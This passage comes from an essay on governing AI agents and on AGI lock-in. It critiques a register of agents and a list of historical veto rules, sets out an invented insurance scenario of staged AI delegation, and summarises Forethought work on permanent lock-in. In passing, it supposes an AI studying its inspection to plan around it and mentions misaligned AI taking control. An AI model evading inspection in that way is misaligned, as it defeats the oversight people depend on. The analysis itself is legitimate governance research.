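An agent also keeps following its instruction after the person who gave it has changed jobs, and it stores the instruction but not the reason for it. In one 2026 survey, 82% of organisations had discovered unapproved agents running in their systems, and only a fifth had a procedure for shutting down old ones. The survey was done for a company that sells control tools and had an interest in alarming results. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a register that gives every agent a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions it needs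 and an expiry date. They also want AI companies to publish how long each new generation took to build and how long an independent team took to check it.

They collected fifty older rules to show that such rules are not new. Examples include the football referee, the power of attorney and the cord that lets any Toyota worker stop the production line. They tagged each rule by the question it helps to answer. Fourteen concern who inside an organisation can say no, thirteen outside checks, ten checking that keeps pace with events, and five publicity. The other eight illustrate the whole argument. They report that almost all fifty began as one rule that one party adopted without waiting for others, and conclude that one AI company could start alone.

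The list is weak evidence for that conclusion. Rosenbacke and colleagues chose the examples to illustrate their principles, and they say the examples aren't evidence that the same arrangements would work for AI. They didn't look for similar rules that people tried and abandoned. Their table has no column for who started each item or whether they acted alone, so readers can't use it to check the main finding. Some entries seem to contradict that finding. The 1987 missile treaty needed two governments, and the international rules on bank capital came from a committee of many countries. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions.

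The collection shows that people have built a power to say no into very different kinds of work. It also includes failures, such as the auditor that signed Enron's accounts while Enron paid it millions. The ten mechanisms for keeping pace matter most for runaway AGI, but their analogies are the weakest. An AI system might get faster while it waits for inspection, or study the inspection and plan around it, which a ship in quarantine can't do.

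### A company that delegates in stages

Suppose an insurance company employs 400 people to settle claims and hands their work to AI in five stages. All the figures are invented.

| Stage | What the company does | Who can still say no | Time to undo | One-off cost to undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI recommends and people decide | Every claims handler | A day | Almost nothing |
| 2 | AI settles small claims and people check one in twenty | The handlers who check | A month | $0.5 million |
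| 3 | AI settles all claims and the company dismisses 300 handlers | The 100 who hear appeals | A year | $12 million |
| 4 | The company's agents deal directly with the agents of garages and hospitals | The head of claims | Three years | $40 million, if the garages and hospitals cooperate |
| 5 | AI checks the other AIs and writes the board's reports | The board, if it hears of a problem | Unknown | Unknown |

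After paying for the AI, the company saves $80,000 a year for each handler it dismisses, or $24 million in total. If its annual profit was $20 million, it is now $44 million, and the company could rehire everyone and still make money. Then its rivals do the same and cut their prices. The company has to match them, and its profit falls back to $20 million. Rehiring the handlers would now mean a loss of $4 million a year. The fall in prices made going back unaffordable, although nobody at the company chose that.

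The chief executive has the formal power to switch the AI off at every stage. At stage 1 customers would hardly notice, but at stage 4 payments would stop the same day. At stage 5 the chief executive might never learn of a reason to switch it off. The company first loses the ability to reverse its decision without serious disruption, and later the ability to detect problems. It has passed a soft point of no return, though only for one company's claims.

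A regulator could make it possible to return to human claims handling by requiring every insurer to keep 50 extra handlers who settle some claims without AI. This company would give up $4 million of its annual savings, but it wouldn't lose customers to cheaper rivals, because they would have the same duty. The handlers could train others in an emergency, and they might notice if the AI's decisions started to differ from theirs. One such rule could preserve more control than thousands of companies would keep by choice, and slow adoption would give lawmakers time to pass it.

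### Decisions after AGI

The fatalist argument is only about decisions made before a runaway. If people build AGI and keep control of it, they will have more decisions to make, and some could last far longer than any law or treaty has so far.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, Forethought, 2023) defines a feature of the world as locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards. Extinction is one example. A locked-in society can keep changing, but far fewer long-run outcomes remain possible.

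Institutions drift today because their founders die and their successors want other things. AGI could do all of an institution's work, and digital error correction could preserve a record of its goals almost perfectly. Finnveden and colleagues argue that such an institution could pursue nearly any chosen values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. If experience changed some of its AIs, it could restart an original copy and ask it for a ruling, or take a majority vote among many copies. If each of 11 copies had an independent 10% chance of having drifted, the chance that most of them had drifted would be about 3 in 10,000. But if one new discovery could change all of them at once, the risk would stay close to 10%.

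MacAskill adds more mechanisms in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He imagines Stalin training an AGI to imitate him closely, then filling the government, police and army with copies of it. The table lists the main mechanisms and, for each, a decision it would leave to people who still had control.

| Mechanism | Why its effects could last | Decision people would face |
|---|---|---|
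| AGI that enforces a constitution or treaty | Copies of the original AGI check its successors | What the rules are, and who can change them |
| Immortality | Rulers no longer die and make way for others | Whether anyone may hold power without a time limit |
| Designed minds | Makers choose what AIs, and perhaps children, will want | Which preferences makers may build in |
| Self-modification | People can make their own beliefs unshakeable | Whether to allow changes that can't be undone |
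| Settlement of space | If star systems are easy to defend, the first owners keep them | Who gets which |

Advanced AI could also remove the shocks that used to bring regimes down. Rulers could foresee trouble and prevent rebellions, and once people had invented every possible technology, no new one would upset the balance of power.

In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill puts the chance that an intelligence explosion starts within ten years at more than one in three. The technologies it makes possible could then arrive within years or decades. He expects this century to reduce the variance in the future's value (how widely the possible outcomes differ) by about a third, mostly through things other than extinction or AI takeover. By this estimate, which is a personal judgement, later generations would still settle about two-thirds of the variance,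 whereas a fatalist expects AGI to leave them almost nothing to settle.

### Reasons to doubt lasting lock-in

Past attempts to lock in a particular future have mostly failed. MacAskill responds that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably before it settles into a slot. His comparison shows that a long period of change can end, but it doesn't show that the current one will.

Finnveden and colleagues claim only that extreme stability is feasible. They accept that almost nobody might want an institution they could never change, and that most people might arrive at similar values after enough thought, in which case early decisions would matter less. The institution they describe also needs AI that reliably pursues its founders' goals, which nobody yet knows how to build. They think that if people keep building stronger AI without solving this problem, misaligned AI could end up in charge.

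Conflict is a better reason for doubt. A reader of MacAskill's summary asked what would happen if several immortal rulers or AI institutions with different values fought one another. Natural selection might continue among them, and the future would be no more settled than the course of evolution. Preventing this would require one dominant power, defence that is much easier than attack, or a treaty among the rivals that AGI enforces.

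Davidson describes an obstacle to such a treaty. One country's AI would have to inspect the code and training data of the other's AI to know whether it would keep the agreement. But the other country might refuse until it trusted the inspecting AI not to pass on its secrets, and it would need its own inspection to establish that trust.

An institution could also protect its values by keeping its AIs away from unsettling arguments, or even by halting progress in philosophy and technology. It would probably fall behind any rivals that kept learning, so this method suits a power that already dominates the world. How power is shared when AGI arrives therefore affects how much anyone can lock in later.

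People who still had control could set their early arrangements to expire. MacAskill thinks countries may want AGI-enforced treaties to avoid war, and he notes that these need not last forever. A twenty-year treaty would leave the next generation a real choice about renewing it, unless most voters by then were minds that someone had designed to vote for renewal.
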